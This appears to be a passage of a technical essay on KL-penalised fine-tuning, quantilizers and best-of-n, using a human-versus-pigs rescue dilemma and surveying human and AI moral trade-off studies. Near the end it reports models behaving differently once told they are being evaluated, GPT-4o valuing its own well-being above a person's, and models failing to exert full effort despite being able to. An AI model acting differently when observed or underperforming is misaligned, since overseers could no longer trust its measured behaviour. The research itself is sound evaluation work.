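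The methods also respond differently to small preferences. A quantilizer uses only the ranking, so if the reward for saving the pigs is higher by just 0.001, a 0.1-quantilizer raises the probability of saving them from 2% to 20%. The penalized optimum at β = 0.1 raises it only to 2.02%, and exceeds the quantilizer's 20% once the difference in reward is more than 0.25. The penalty therefore changes the model's behavior less when graders barely care, while the quantilizer is far safer when a grader is badly and confidently wrong.

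*GARDO* (2025), a paper on image generators, points out that if the measured reward ranks the worse of two equally likely samples higher, the penalized optimum favors it. At β = 0.1, overrating an answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds by 148. A quantilizer caps how much an answer's probability can grow, and the cap doesn't depend on the size of the error.

Developers could constrain the ratio directly. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this, solves for the best policy under the constraint, and uses the solution to fine-tune large models and control robots. A quantilizer's cap is always relative to the trusted distribution, whereas PPO, the algorithm used in the early experiments, discourages large changes relative to the policy from the latest round. PPO's changes can therefore compound over many rounds. A limit of 1.2 per round allows a factor of 38 after twenty rounds.

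### Best-of-n and the reward–KL frontier

A forum commenter points out that best-of-n and ideal training with a KL constraint are also optimal, each by a different criterion from the quantilizer's. The commenter adds that practical algorithms such as PPO seem to have trouble reaching the highest reward available at each KL divergence.

Comparing methods this way requires knowing the KL divergence of best-of-n. Researchers have long used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n, which gives 1.40 nats for n = 10. Beirami and colleagues showed that this is only an upper bound. In their example, π0 chooses between two answers with equal probability. The true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is nearly exact when every possible response is very unlikely, which is the case for long texts.

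Both cases apply to the fire. Suppose π0 saves the pigs 2% of the time. Best-of-10 then saves them at most 18% of the time, with a divergence of 0.26 nats if we count only the verdict. If we count the full text, and the scorer also ranks the wording, the divergence is about 1.40 nats, mostly from changes in how the model words its answer.

Best-of-n is very efficient by several measures. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) finds that it achieves essentially the highest possible win rate against π0's responses at a given KL divergence. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also proves a form of optimality for this win rate, but notes that best-of-n is suboptimal for expected reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the frontier for expected reward, tests PPO, GRPO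 and best-of-n against it, and finds that best-of-n comes close.

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proves that best-of-n and the ideal KL-constrained policy become equivalent for long texts, if n is the exponential of the allowed divergence. The proof treats a text as a series of independent tokens, each of which adds a little to the reward. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the analysis to models whose tokens depend on earlier ones. In a moral dilemma, however, almost all the reward may depend on a single verdict. This explains why, in the table, best-of-10 gives our answer 0.1% of the time and a policy within ln 10 nats gives it 32%.

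*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) has an example that looks more like a dilemma. It has three answers, with probabilities of 75%, 20% and 5% and rewards of 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-n stays well below the frontier here until n is around 50. By our calculation, best-of-10 gives the rarest answer 40% of the time, for an average reward of 0.42. The ideal penalized policy with the same KL divergence gives that answer 62% of the time, for an average reward of 0.53. Best-of-10 therefore gets less reward per nat, but for someone who distrusts the reward, giving the highest-reward answer less often is a safety margin.

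LessWrong's overview page *Quantilization* calls a true quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a buildable design. Some commenters disagree, suggesting that one could sample from a language model, use a reward model to estimate where the top tenth begins, and reject anything below it. In the 2022 forum post *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Adam Jermyn accepts that this would work but doubts that it is worth the trouble. Sampling from the top fraction q takes a number of samples that grows as 1/q, while the gain in optimization grows only as the logarithm of 1/q, and every gain in power weakens the guarantee. In reply, one commenter says that the aim was to be safer than systems that do not start from human behavior, not to make language models safer than they already are.

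Taylor's proof requires only that the average hidden cost under π0 be finite, so the guarantee can hold even if the cost of an action has no upper limit, contrary to another reply. The reply still has a practical point, because if one response in a billion is catastrophic, nobody will learn the average cost by sampling from π0, and the bound of ten times that average will be unknown too.

### What a moral judgment costs

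The theorem is about costs, but the cost of saving the pigs isn't obvious. One definition from discussions of quantilizers sets an action's cost to how much worse it is than doing nothing, or to zero if it is better, so costs are never negative. But in the fire, doing nothing lets everyone die. Both rescues are better than that, so both have a cost of zero, and the bound gives no reason to choose one over the other.

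We could instead measure the welfare lost compared with the best available choice. The answer then depends on the disputed moral question. If the stranger matters more than any number of pigs, only the 2% of π0's responses that save the pigs lose welfare, and a 0.1-quantilizer multiplies the expected loss by at most ten. If 200 pigs matter more than the stranger, π0 makes the worse choice 98% of the time. The bound on the expected loss is then 9.8 times the largest possible loss, so it rules out nothing, and a quantilizer based on π0 offers no protection against errors that π0 usually makes.

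A third possibility is to let the cost be 1 if the answer departs from conventional human judgment and 0 if it doesn't. This cost is never negative, and we can estimate its average under π0 by asking the model many times and comparing its answers with surveys. By the theorem, unconventional answers then become at most 1/q times as common. I think the theorem supports the claim about welfare trade-offs only on this reading, and even then it doesn't show whether conventional answers are good.

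Even so, someone has to choose q. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of agents, calls quantilization risky because lowering q seems to keep improving performance while the risk rises, until a failure that may be sudden. In the fire example, if π0 saves the pigs 2% of the time, the ceiling is 20% at q = 0.1 and 40% at q = 0.05. The failure comes at q = 0.02, where the ceiling reaches 100% and the quantilizer may save the pigs every time. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. A language model is an obvious candidate, though it imitates people imperfectly.

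Repeated use also weakens the quantilizer's guarantee, because a deployed model answers the same kind of question many times and the cap applies to each answer separately. Suppose a hospital or a government asks twice and acts only if both answers favor the animals. This happens 0.04% of the time under π0 and up to 4% of the time under a 0.1-quantilizer, a hundredfold increase. If the harm adds up over the answers, the total is still at most ten times that of π0. If the harm depends on a pattern of answers, the bound is multiplied by ten for each answer in the pattern. Quantilizing over whole sequences of answers restores the original bound but leaves much less room for improving each answer. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

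### How far the analogy holds

| What the quantilizer's guarantee relies on | Whether the KL penalty has it |
|---|---|
| A trusted distribution that stays the same | Yes, if developers never reset π0 |
| A cap on how much likelier any response can become | Only if the reward is bounded, and the cap is useful only if β is large compared with the reward's range |
| Protection that does not weaken as errors in the score grow | No |
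| Costs that are never negative | This depends on the meaning of "cost", and the problem is the same for both methods |
| A policy that matches the one in the theorem | Not in general. Trained quantilizers are approximate too, but best-of-n has its cap by construction |

The commenter who called the KL penalty a more elegant version of quantilization was right about the general idea, but the penalty lacks the part of quantilization that provides the guarantee. It limits an average of logarithms, so the probability of one rare answer can still increase enormously. At the values of β in the early experiments, the quantilizer theorem gives no useful assurance about the fire.

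Developers could guarantee a cap on how many times as likely any answer becomes. They could bound the reward and set β to at least the reward's range divided by the logarithm of the cap, or they could leave π0 untrained and use best-of-n with a small n. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 1, no answer becomes more than about 2.7 times as likely. That keeps rare answers rare, but if a model already saves the pigs 40% of the time, the cap allows a probability above 100% and so has no effect.

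## What people judge and what the starting model says

The earlier fire examples assumed a reference model that saves the pigs 2% of the time. Surveys give a better estimate of how often people would save them, though the rate varies with the species, the number of animals and the kind of harm. Measuring a language model's starting rate takes some care.

### Two sinking boats

In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2020) put a very similar dilemma to 222 American adults and 207 children aged 5 to 9. Two boats are sinking, nobody on board can swim, and the participant can save only one boat. One boat holds one human, and the other holds 1, 2, 10 or 100 dogs or pigs. Other questions put one animal on one boat and up to 100 humans on the other. Participants could also say that they couldn't decide. Two check questions set one human against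 ten plates and one human against ten worms, and the researchers excluded people who got both wrong.

Kahane and Caviola (2022), in *Are the folk utilitarian about animals?*, give the results for 100 pigs, which complete this table:

| In the boats | Adults who saved the human | Children who saved the animals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 human, 1 dog | 85% | 28% |
| 1 human, 100 dogs | 61% | 71% |
| 1 human, 1 pig | 93% | 18% |
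| 1 human, 100 pigs | over 77% | 53% |

Kahane and Caviola give the 28% figure as 35%, which is actually the share of children who saved the human. The original paper's abstract claims that almost all adults chose one human over even a hundred dogs or pigs. That is hard to reconcile with the 61% figure for dogs.

The answers seem to reflect what people think is right, not just what they prefer. Wilks and colleagues asked another 64 adults and 61 children which boat a Mr. X, who always does the right thing, would choose, and the results were much the same. Children's ratings of the intelligence and sentience of humans, dogs and pigs were similar to adults' ratings, so beliefs about animals' minds don't explain the gap between the age groups. The researchers suspect that people learn to give humans strong priority during adolescence. Adults presumably wrote most of the text that language models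 learn from, so the adult column is the right comparison for models.

With one pig in the other boat, 3% of adults saved the pig, so the made-up 2% was close. But the share of adults who did not save the human rose from 7% with one pig to almost 23% with a hundred. Some of that 23% couldn't decide. If we count them as saving the pigs, fine-tuning a reference model that matched these adults at β = 0.1 would produce an even split with a reward difference of 0.12, instead of the 0.39 in the earlier examples. If each pig also counts for a hundredth of the stranger and the 23% stays the same beyond 100 pigs, the break-even number at β = 1 falls from 489 pigs to about 221. A 0.1-quantilizer would offer no protection, because it can make a choice up to ten times as likely as it is under the reference model, and ten times 23% is more than 100%.

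### Killing ten people to save a hundred pigs

Kahane and Caviola also report a study about killing. In each question 100 individuals will die unless the participant kills 10 others.

| Kill | To save | Morally right | Never right, however many it saves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 humans | 100 pigs | 4.2% | 83.8% |
| 10 humans | 100 humans | 51.4% | 46.5% |
| 10 pigs | 100 pigs | 80.3% | 18.3% |
| 10 pigs | 100 humans | 83.8% | 14.8% |

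The 83.8% in the first row partly reflects an objection to killing, since 46.5% also refuse to kill ten humans for any number of other humans. It is therefore not the share of people for whom no number of pigs could ever matter as much as a human. At least 37% of participants would accept killing ten humans for some number of humans but for no number of pigs. Nobody has to kill anyone in the fire, so the boats are the better comparison.

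The share of people who refuse absolutely also depends on the story. In another of these studies, 918 participants read about a vaccine that researchers could develop only by fatally infecting 10 healthy individuals. This time 65% said it was never right to kill 10 humans to save more humans, and 25% said it was never right to kill 10 pigs to save more pigs. Kahane and Caviola conclude that most people recognize a constraint against killing that weakens, but does not vanish, as the victim's moral status falls. A reward that only adds up welfare would therefore depart from common opinion even when all the animals involved are pigs.

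### Species, suffering and wording

In *Becoming Speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) used the boats again, with monkeys, in the United States and Spain. When the choice was between a person and a monkey of ordinary abilities, the share of Spanish adults who saved the person was 71 percentage points higher than the share who saved the monkey. With five monkeys, the gap shrank to 15 points. Even when the researchers described the person and a single monkey as equally smart, the gap was still 60 points in Spain and 62 in the United States.

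Five monkeys had more effect on people's judgments in the Spanish study than a hundred dogs had in the American one. The choice of species may explain little of this difference, since Paruzel-Czachura (2024) found that Polish adults and children favor humans more strongly over chimpanzees than over dogs. The Spanish study used a convenience sample of 91 adults, who had just heard a story in which magical snow made some monkeys as clever as people.

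People's judgments also depend on the kind of harm. In *Avoiding Animal Suffering and Preserving Human Lives*, Myers, Preston and Sanborn (2025) asked 163 British students to compare pairs of victims, including a person, a dog, a cow, an octopus and an ant. Half the students judged painless killing and half judged torture. In both groups, students condemned the act more strongly the more they thought the victim could feel. Whether the victim was human also affected judgments of killing, but it had no detectable additional effect on judgments of torture. A model could therefore give conventional answers about deaths in a fire and unconventional ones about pain on farms, or the reverse.

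People seem to favor animals more when asked about public policy than in the dilemmas. In *Fairness Judgments About Animals*, Espinosa and Treich (2025) asked a representative sample of 1,526 French people how much animal suffering should count in public decisions, compared with an equal amount of human suffering. Most wanted it to count at least equally. This doesn't directly contradict the boat dilemma results, because someone can give equal weight to equal suffering and still think that a drowning person loses far more than a drowning pig. But most people who endorse the principle probably haven't worked out how many pigs it would take to outweigh one person. People also prioritize humans less when asked to think emotionally instead of deliberatively (Caviola, 2020).

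### Insects, fish and very large numbers

The best evidence for numbers far above 100 is *Perceived Moral Value of Animals and Cortical Neuron Count*, a survey that the research group Rethink Priorities drafted in 2019 and later released as a blog post. It has 526 responses from Americans, who could state how many animals of each kind equal one adult human in moral value or write "no number".

| Animal | 30th percentile | Median | 60th percentile | 70th percentile |
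|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 5 | 50 | 300 | 112,000 |
| Chickens | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 | no number |
| Lobsters | 50 | 1,000 | 100,000 | no number |

The answers vary so widely that the median describes almost nobody. At least half of these respondents thought that 50 pigs or fewer were worth as much as a human, yet over 77% of the adults in the boat study saved one human over 100 pigs. Rethink Priorities itself expected concrete questions about saving lives to produce lower values for animals. The low numbers may also be unreliable, because between 14% and 33% of respondents, depending on the species, answered "1", and anyone who typed 1 every time would have passed the survey's attention check, which asked how many humans equal one human. One reader also pointed out that the average American eats more than 1,000 chickens in a lifetime.

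Fish and insects appear only in rankings, so we can't infer how many of them anyone would trade for a person. In *How Children and Adults Value Different Animal Lives* (2021), 152 adults and 241 children ranked 19 species, including humans, by priority for a scarce medicine. Adults put humans first. Mammals ranked near the top and invertebrates near the bottom, with sharks in between and bees above most other invertebrates. Children under about eight ranked the dog above the human.

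None of these surveys compares a human with a stated number of fish or insects, and none of the rescues involves more than 100 animals. So they offer no baseline for a fire with 10,000 pigs, let alone a million shrimp. Extrapolation doesn't help much. If the log-odds kept rising with each tenfold increase as they did between 1 and 100 pigs, adults would be evenly split at somewhat over 5,000 pigs. But if half of them would refuse to save the pigs over the human at any number, they would never reach an even split. An impartial sum is most likely, when the numbers are large, to recommend something that shocks people, and we have to guess what they would say in those cases.

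### Animals in ordinary text

Pretrained models learn from text, and we have some direct evidence of how text treats animals. In *Speciesism in everyday language*, Leach, Kitchin and colleagues (2022) used word embeddings, which place words from similar contexts close together in an abstract space. The embeddings came from billions of words of text, from sources including news, Wikipedia, Twitter, film scripts, old books and recorded conversations. They measured whether words for humans lay closer than words for animals to terms of value, such as "important", relative to terms like "worthless".

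Humans were more closely associated with words for value than animals were. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations for companion animals, 1.04 for food animals such as pigs, and 1.07 for unappealing wild animals such as snakes. For comparison, the gap between humans and things like rubble and garbage was 1.35. When the test used words for concern and indifference instead, humans and companion animals were statistically indistinguishable, but food animals scored 0.58 lower than humans.

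The ordering (people, then pets, then livestock) resembles the adults' answers about the boats, so a model trained on such text probably starts with some preference for the stranger. But these word associations contain no exchange rate, so we can't use them to predict whether a model would save the pigs 3% of the time or 23%.

More basically, a distribution over text differs from a survey because people who write more have more influence on it, whereas a survey counts each person once. Hardly anyone writes that they would save a person from a fire before saving some pigs. Those who discuss such cases at length are often philosophers and campaigners, and many raise them to challenge the usual answer. So a model might learn the ordinary view from millions of documents written by people who take it for granted, but still give odd answers to the dilemma because the documents that most resemble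 it are unusual.

### Questioning a pretrained model

A pretrained model continues a document. After the fire dilemma, it might produce a second dilemma, as in a worksheet, or four options labelled A to D, or a forum reply making fun of the question. To get a verdict, a tester has to supply a context in which a verdict comes next, and that context influences the verdict. The same model might rarely answer that the pigs should be saved when the text looks like a fire-service manual, but often give that answer when it looks like an animal charity's newsletter. Both answers could be excellent predictions of how the document continues, but neither is an opinion of the kind a survey respondent has.

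A tester can make the result less arbitrary:

- Write the dilemma in several formats and report the spread of answers, as well as the average.
- Swap the order and labels of the options, since a model may simply favor whichever comes first.
- Offer "can't decide", because the people in the boat study had that option.
- Add up the probabilities of all the phrasings that amount to the same answer, or sample a few hundred continuations and sort them.

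Sampling can estimate how often a model gives a moderately rare answer. If the true rate is 3%, 400 samples would usually give an estimate between about 1% and 5%. An answer with a rate of one in a million would almost certainly not appear in those samples, so the tester would have to calculate its rate from the token probabilities.

The fine-tuning format is the most important context for judging the KL penalty, because the penalty compares π with π0 on the training prompts in that format. The tester should therefore question π0 in the same format. Pretraining data may contain little text like it, and π0's answers there could differ considerably from its answers to an ordinary questionnaire.

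If 77% of adults save the stranger, most of them would presumably give the same answer tomorrow. A model that matches the survey perfectly gives different answers from one sample to the next, and abandons the stranger up to 23% of the time. Many people would rather have a model that always gives the majority's answer. Hardly anyone would object to such a model, but by the definition used here it is slightly unconventional, because its KL divergence from the survey is 0.26 nats (ln(1/0.77)).

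### Which checkpoint is the reference

π0 is usually an instruction-tuned model, which is easier to test because it answers questions. But its answers partly reflect the examples it imitated in SFT, which a small group of people or another model may have written. Training on documents about animals can also change a model's values before reinforcement learning starts.

None of this affects the penalty, which measures distance from π0, not from the public. The two distances are easy to add in log-odds. Among adults who chose one or the other, the log-odds of saving one pig over one human are ln(3/93), or −3.43. Suppose SFT produces a π0 that saves the pig 20% of the time, which is −1.39 in log-odds. That model is already 2.05 away from the adults, but its penalty is zero. If reinforcement learning then rewards saving the pig by 1 more than saving the human, with β = 1, the log-odds rise to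 −0.39 and the policy saves the pig 40% of the time. Its KL divergence from π0 is only 0.11 nats. If π0 had matched the adults, the same training would have produced a policy that saves the pig 8% of the time.

Using the pretrained model as π0 would tie the policy more directly to human text. But much of the divergence would then come from learning to respond like an assistant, which the penalty would also discourage. Developers would probably lower β to compensate, and that would also weaken the constraint on moral answers. The total KL divergence would be an even worse measure of how the model's answer about the fire had changed, because a change in format can easily add more divergence than a change in verdict.

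### Whether convention is a good standard

Suppose that π0 does answer as most adults would. People still disagree about whether a developer should want to keep it that way.

The first argument for following convention is that the alternative is so uncertain. An impartial sum needs a figure for how much a pig loses compared with a person, and a grader who gets it wrong by a factor of a hundred will reward the wrong rescue in many cases. Every copy of the model will then make the same mistake, and any human deaths that result can't be reversed. Common intuitions might also reflect considerations that nobody has managed to put into a formula. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, whom Kahane and Caviola quote, holds that we should trust them by default unless we can explain them away, for example as factual errors or collective self-interest. Also, if most people would save the stranger, a company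 that trains its model to do otherwise has made a life-and-death decision for them. If people later change their minds, developers can retrain the model.

Critics reply that we *can* explain these intuitions away, at least in part. Kahane and Caviola describe an experiment in which participants judged it more wrong to sacrifice patients who had permanently lost all capacity for pleasure and pain to save a larger number of such patients than to sacrifice puppies to save a larger number of puppies. That looks like concern for species membership as such. In another study, people who favored humans more strongly also tended to hold more racist and sexist attitudes, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.41. People who eat meat also have an interest in believing that animals matter little. If the common view is a prejudice, a penalty that keeps a model close to that view preserves the prejudice. And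 because models advise people and write text that later models learn from, the prejudice could outlast the generation that held it. Retraining models after opinion changes won't solve this problem if the models help keep opinion from changing.

This argument is serious, but a correlation with racism doesn't show that a belief is false. Kahane and Caviola think the evidence is too weak to discredit the priority for humans entirely, and conclude that a defensible version of it would put the value of humans and animals much closer together. Even that version could still value one stranger above a hundred pigs.

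The argument from caution has a limit too. It is persuasive in the fire, where a person dies if the model makes the unconventional choice, but on farming the conventional choice is itself drastic. Espinosa and Treich put the number of land animals killed for food at about 80 billion a year, so if the usual view of meat is wrong, it is not cautious for a model to repeat it.

The surveys also may not show what people want from a machine. *Humans first* (Caviola, 2022) found that many participants thought every individual should put its own species first. On that view, the stranger has a special claim on a human rescuer, just as a pig would be right to save the pigs. Someone who holds this view could choose to save the stranger in every survey and still have no settled opinion about what a language model should do.

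## Measuring the trade-offs of trained models

Researchers can check whether trained models answer as people do. They have given models surveys written for humans, calculated exchange rates from thousands of small choices, and put models in charge of simulated tractors. The results depend heavily on the method. In the sinking-boat dilemmas, the models put humans first even more firmly than human adults do.

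### Survey questions put to models

Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Speciesism in AI*, gave seven models the boat dilemmas and two other surveys that people had already answered. They asked each model every question 50 times, and repeated the question if an answer was invalid.

In the boat scenarios, saving one human over N animals earns log₂(2N) points, so the choice counts for more when the other boat holds more animals. A respondent who saves the human over 1, 2, 10 and 100 animals scores 1 + 2 + 4.32 + 7.64 = 14.97, the maximum. The last column of the table gives the average score on the Speciesism Scale, which runs from 1 to 7 and measures agreement with statements about animals, for example that humans may use them however they want.

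| Respondents | Human over dogs | Human over pigs | Speciesism Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14.97 | 14.97 | 2.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 14.46 | 14.97 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.35 | 14.97 | 2.12 |
| GPT-4o | 14.97 | 14.97 | 2.38 |
| Grok 3 | 14.97 | 14.97 | 2.49 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.97 | 14.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen3 | 13.41 | 14.31 | 2.49 |
| Adults | 9.89 | 12.30 | 3.64 |
| Children | 0.24 | 4.58 | not asked |

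Six of the seven models chose the human over the pigs every time. A model with no exceptions in 50 samples could still have a true exception rate of up to about 6%, but almost 23% of adults did not save the human when the other boat held 100 pigs. Gemini's score for dogs is what it would get if it did not save the human in 4 of 50 samples (8%) of the 100-dog dilemma, compared with 39% of adults.

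Yet every model scored below the human average on the Speciesism Scale, most of them well below. The gap was wider in the third survey, in which a human and a chimpanzee are dying and there is medicine for only one. Each is described as having high or low cognitive capacity, but both have the same capacity to suffer. Answers run from 1 (definitely save the first) to 7 (definitely save the second), with 4 for no preference. When the two had equal cognitive capacities, all seven models answered 4 in all 50 samples, while people clearly favored the human, with averages of 1.7 and 2.1. When the chimpanzee had the higher cognitive capacity, people still favored the human, but five of the models favored the chimpanzee, and DeepSeek-R1 answered 7 every time.

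Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that the models give weight to cognitive capacity rather than species. The boat dilemmas don't mention capacities, so a model could assume that the human has more. That would explain the choice of one human over one pig, but a model would have to weigh capacity very heavily to choose one human over a hundred pigs. The researchers also point out that describing the patients' cognitive capacities may lead a model to use them. It would help to know whether models would also use an attribute that plainly doesn't matter if the prompt described it.

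The paper's other tests have no human scores for comparison, but the results seem to resemble common human attitudes. The researchers showed 17 models 1,003 statements that take the use of animals for granted, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models labelled 86% of the statements speciesist (discriminating by species) but only 34% morally wrong. They condemned fur (49%) more often than meat (28%), which is similar to Western public opinion. In a separate test, four models continued sentences about killing, processing or eating animals. They went along with 59% of the sentences when the animal was a pig, cow or chicken, and objected to 95% when it was a cat, dog or dolphin.

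### Exchange rates from pairwise choices

A survey with fixed numbers can't show how many animals it would take for a model to switch its choice. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) estimated exchange rates from a large set of pairwise choices.

1. They write each outcome as a short text, for example that 500 people from a certain country are saved from terminal illness, and vary the number and the country.
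2. They show a model two outcomes, ask which state of the world it would prefer, and accept only "A" or "B". They ask about ten times, swap the order, and record how often each outcome wins.
3. They assume that the utility of an outcome x varies from one asking to the next along a bell curve, with mean μ(x) and variance σ²(x). The model then picks x over y with probability Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A program finds the means and variances that best reproduce the choices, then selects further pairs that are close in utility or that it has rarely sampled.
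4. For each kind of good, they fit the curve U(N) = a × ln N + b to the means, and drop any good that the curve fits badly.
5. They set the curves of two goods equal and solve for the quantities.

Suppose the utility curves are ln N + 5 for strangers and 0.5 × ln N + 1 for pigs. One stranger then has a utility of 5, which the pigs match at N = e⁸, or about 2,980. Two strangers match about 11,900 pigs, so the exchange rate depends on the quantity. The curve for pigs also rises without limit, so the method would give a number of pigs worth one stranger even for a model that refuses the trade at any number, as many people do.

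The researchers applied the first three steps to 23 models and found that the larger ones made more coherent choices. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which x is chosen over y, y over z and z over x. GPT-4o's choices implied exchange rates of roughly 10 American lives for one Japanese life and roughly 10 Christian lives for one atheist's life. They also implied that GPT-4o's own well-being was worth more than that of a middle-class American. The method can produce exchange rates for animal species too, but the paper discusses only those for people and AI systems.

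Critics on an alignment forum doubted that these numbers measured how much the models valued people's lives. One of them reran the experiments and argued that the models were comparing pieces of news. News that an American has been cured of malaria implies that an American caught malaria, which is rare and worrying. Someone could therefore prefer the news of a cured Nigerian and still value both lives equally. When the critic rewrote each option to state both who would be saved and who would die, the gaps between nationalities and between religions became much smaller in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

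One of the researchers replied that people everywhere get terminal illnesses, so the news does not carry that implication, and that adding the words "who would otherwise die" had barely changed the utilities. The paper also reports that rankings stayed stable across seven languages, different option labels, and long stretches of unrelated software text. But the same researcher agreed that the models have no single utility function, and said that letting them reason before answering brought the exchange rates much closer to 1. That is a large concession, because a model that advises on life-and-death decisions will often reason first.

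Other critics objected that picking "A" or "B" shows what a model says in a questionnaire, not what it would do. The researchers had partly addressed this by also asking open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. But the scenario was hypothetical, and nothing in the question suggested it was real.

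Tests on newer models mostly support the critics. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, to make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The 50 outcomes included human lives and animals. The ranking stayed broadly the same across contexts, but exchange rates shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could move a model's exchange rate from 1,000 pigs in a bare questionnaire to about 400 or 2,500 when it writes for Reddit.

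*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) similarly finds that no single utility function in dollars can explain a model's answers to different types of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also finds that preferences change with how the options are presented.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. They fitted utilities for seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, over outcomes such as saving the lives of various animal species. These utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then gave the models writing tasks framed as a competition and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their text won. Blind judges preferred the text written for a highly ranked outcome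 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Texts written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of their comparisons, so the models could have done better work.

Some evidence points the other way. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, and still found stable preferences, which were stronger and more coherent in more capable models. Those preferences were about the work itself, such as an aversion to tedium, and not about who should live.

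### Paying to spare an animal

In *HarvestBench* (2026), Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues had nine models drive pairs of tractors in a simulated corn harvest. When an animal blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over the animal using no extra fuel, swerve around it (usually using 2 units of fuel from a tank of about 200), or take a longer detour. Rocks test whether the models understand how their choices affect fuel, since hitting one uses 10 units. Every model avoided at least 99% of the rocks, so the models did understand this.

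One version of the instructions told the models that their crew would be scored on crops delivered, teamwork and whether they acted as a moral agent, without saying what counts as moral. A neutral version left out the third criterion and two related phrases. Neither version told the drivers how to treat animals. The researchers later reran the moral version without a section of four short driving rules left over from an earlier design of the game. The table gives the share of encounters in which selected models drove over the animal.

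| Model | Moral version | Moral version without the driving rules | Neutral version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.4% | 0.9–1.2% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.5% | 0.9–1.0% | 98.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.8% | 2.8–3.4% | 99% (reasoning effectively off) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.7% | 3.6–4.2% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.8% | 98.2–99.4% | 98.8% |

A few words about morality thus cut GPT-5.6 Terra's kills from every animal in its way to 3 in 712 encounters. Switching off reasoning raised Haiku's rate from 4.5% to 94.3%, even with the moral instruction in place. The effect of the driving rules is harder to explain, because the only part that bears on animals is that anything else in the tractor's path "gets flattened" without penalty. Brazilek and colleagues restored the rules one at a time, and no single rule had much effect. They suspect that the section as a whole leads the model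 to answer like an operator following a manual.

Price had a smaller effect. Claude Sonnet 5 hit 17% of animals when swerving cost 1 unit and 39% when it cost 8, while GPT-5.6 Terra still spared about 95% at the highest price. All nine models killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which the researchers attribute partly to the farm animals' economic value. This reverses the sentence-completion results, where models defended cats and dolphins but not pigs.

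Nobody has human scores for this game. Most people would presumably not drive over a live pig to save 1% of a tank of fuel, but many people run over animals in video games. So we can't tell how far any of these models is from conventional human judgment. The game also puts no human life at stake, so a model could spare every animal in it and still save one human over any number of pigs.

An earlier benchmark involving some of the same researchers, *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026), has models book trips for customers. The booking that best matches the request harms animals, but nobody tells the model this. Choosing at random would produce an animal-friendly booking roughly 65% of the time. Nine of ten frontier models made animal-friendly bookings less often than that, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 at 19%, and only Claude Opus 4.8 matched chance. A low score may mean only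 that the model did what the customer asked. Of the four models that took both tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash did best on the travel test and worst on the tractor test.

### Checks on a measurement

The precautions for questioning a pretrained model (varying the format, swapping the order of the options, allowing "can't decide") also apply to fine-tuned models. Comparing a model with the public calls for further checks.

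- Prompt wording: if extra text changes the answer, try filler of the same length. Brazilek and colleagues did this with notes about the weather and the radio channel, which had no effect, so prompt length was not the cause.
- Forced choice: don't rely on swapping the options alone. When the models had no clear preference, Mazeika and colleagues found, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B". Averaging over both orders turns this habit into a 50–50 split, which is right for a model that is indifferent. It would be wrong for one that rejects the trade.
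- Missing answers: count refusals instead of discarding them. A content filter stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering 26.5% of the animal encounters in HarvestBench, and the researchers left it out of the results.
- Training-data contamination: change the species, the numbers and the story. Jotautaitė and colleagues assume that their surveys were in the models' training data, so the models may have learned which answers look ethical. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) warns against treating later models' answers to its published dilemmas as fresh evidence.
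- Awareness of being tested: add a version that announces the test. When Brazilek and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 5 that it was in an evaluation, its kill rate fell from 19% to 10%, while Haiku's hardly changed. When they said that the treatment of animals was part of the score, both fell below 1%. The models had probably not guessed what the original game was measuring.
- Vocabulary: if the test compares the probabilities of two texts, use nearly the same words in both. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) explains that a model may find a text likely because it knows the language of animal welfare, without taking the side of the animals.

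### Departures in both directions

In the fire example, a model learns to sacrifice the stranger. In the boat cases, the models departed from human judgment in the opposite direction, almost never letting the human drown. In the chimpanzee cases, they gave animals more weight than people give them. No single label such as "speciesist" or "pro-animal" fits any of these models, and a developer who corrects one departure could easily worsen the other.

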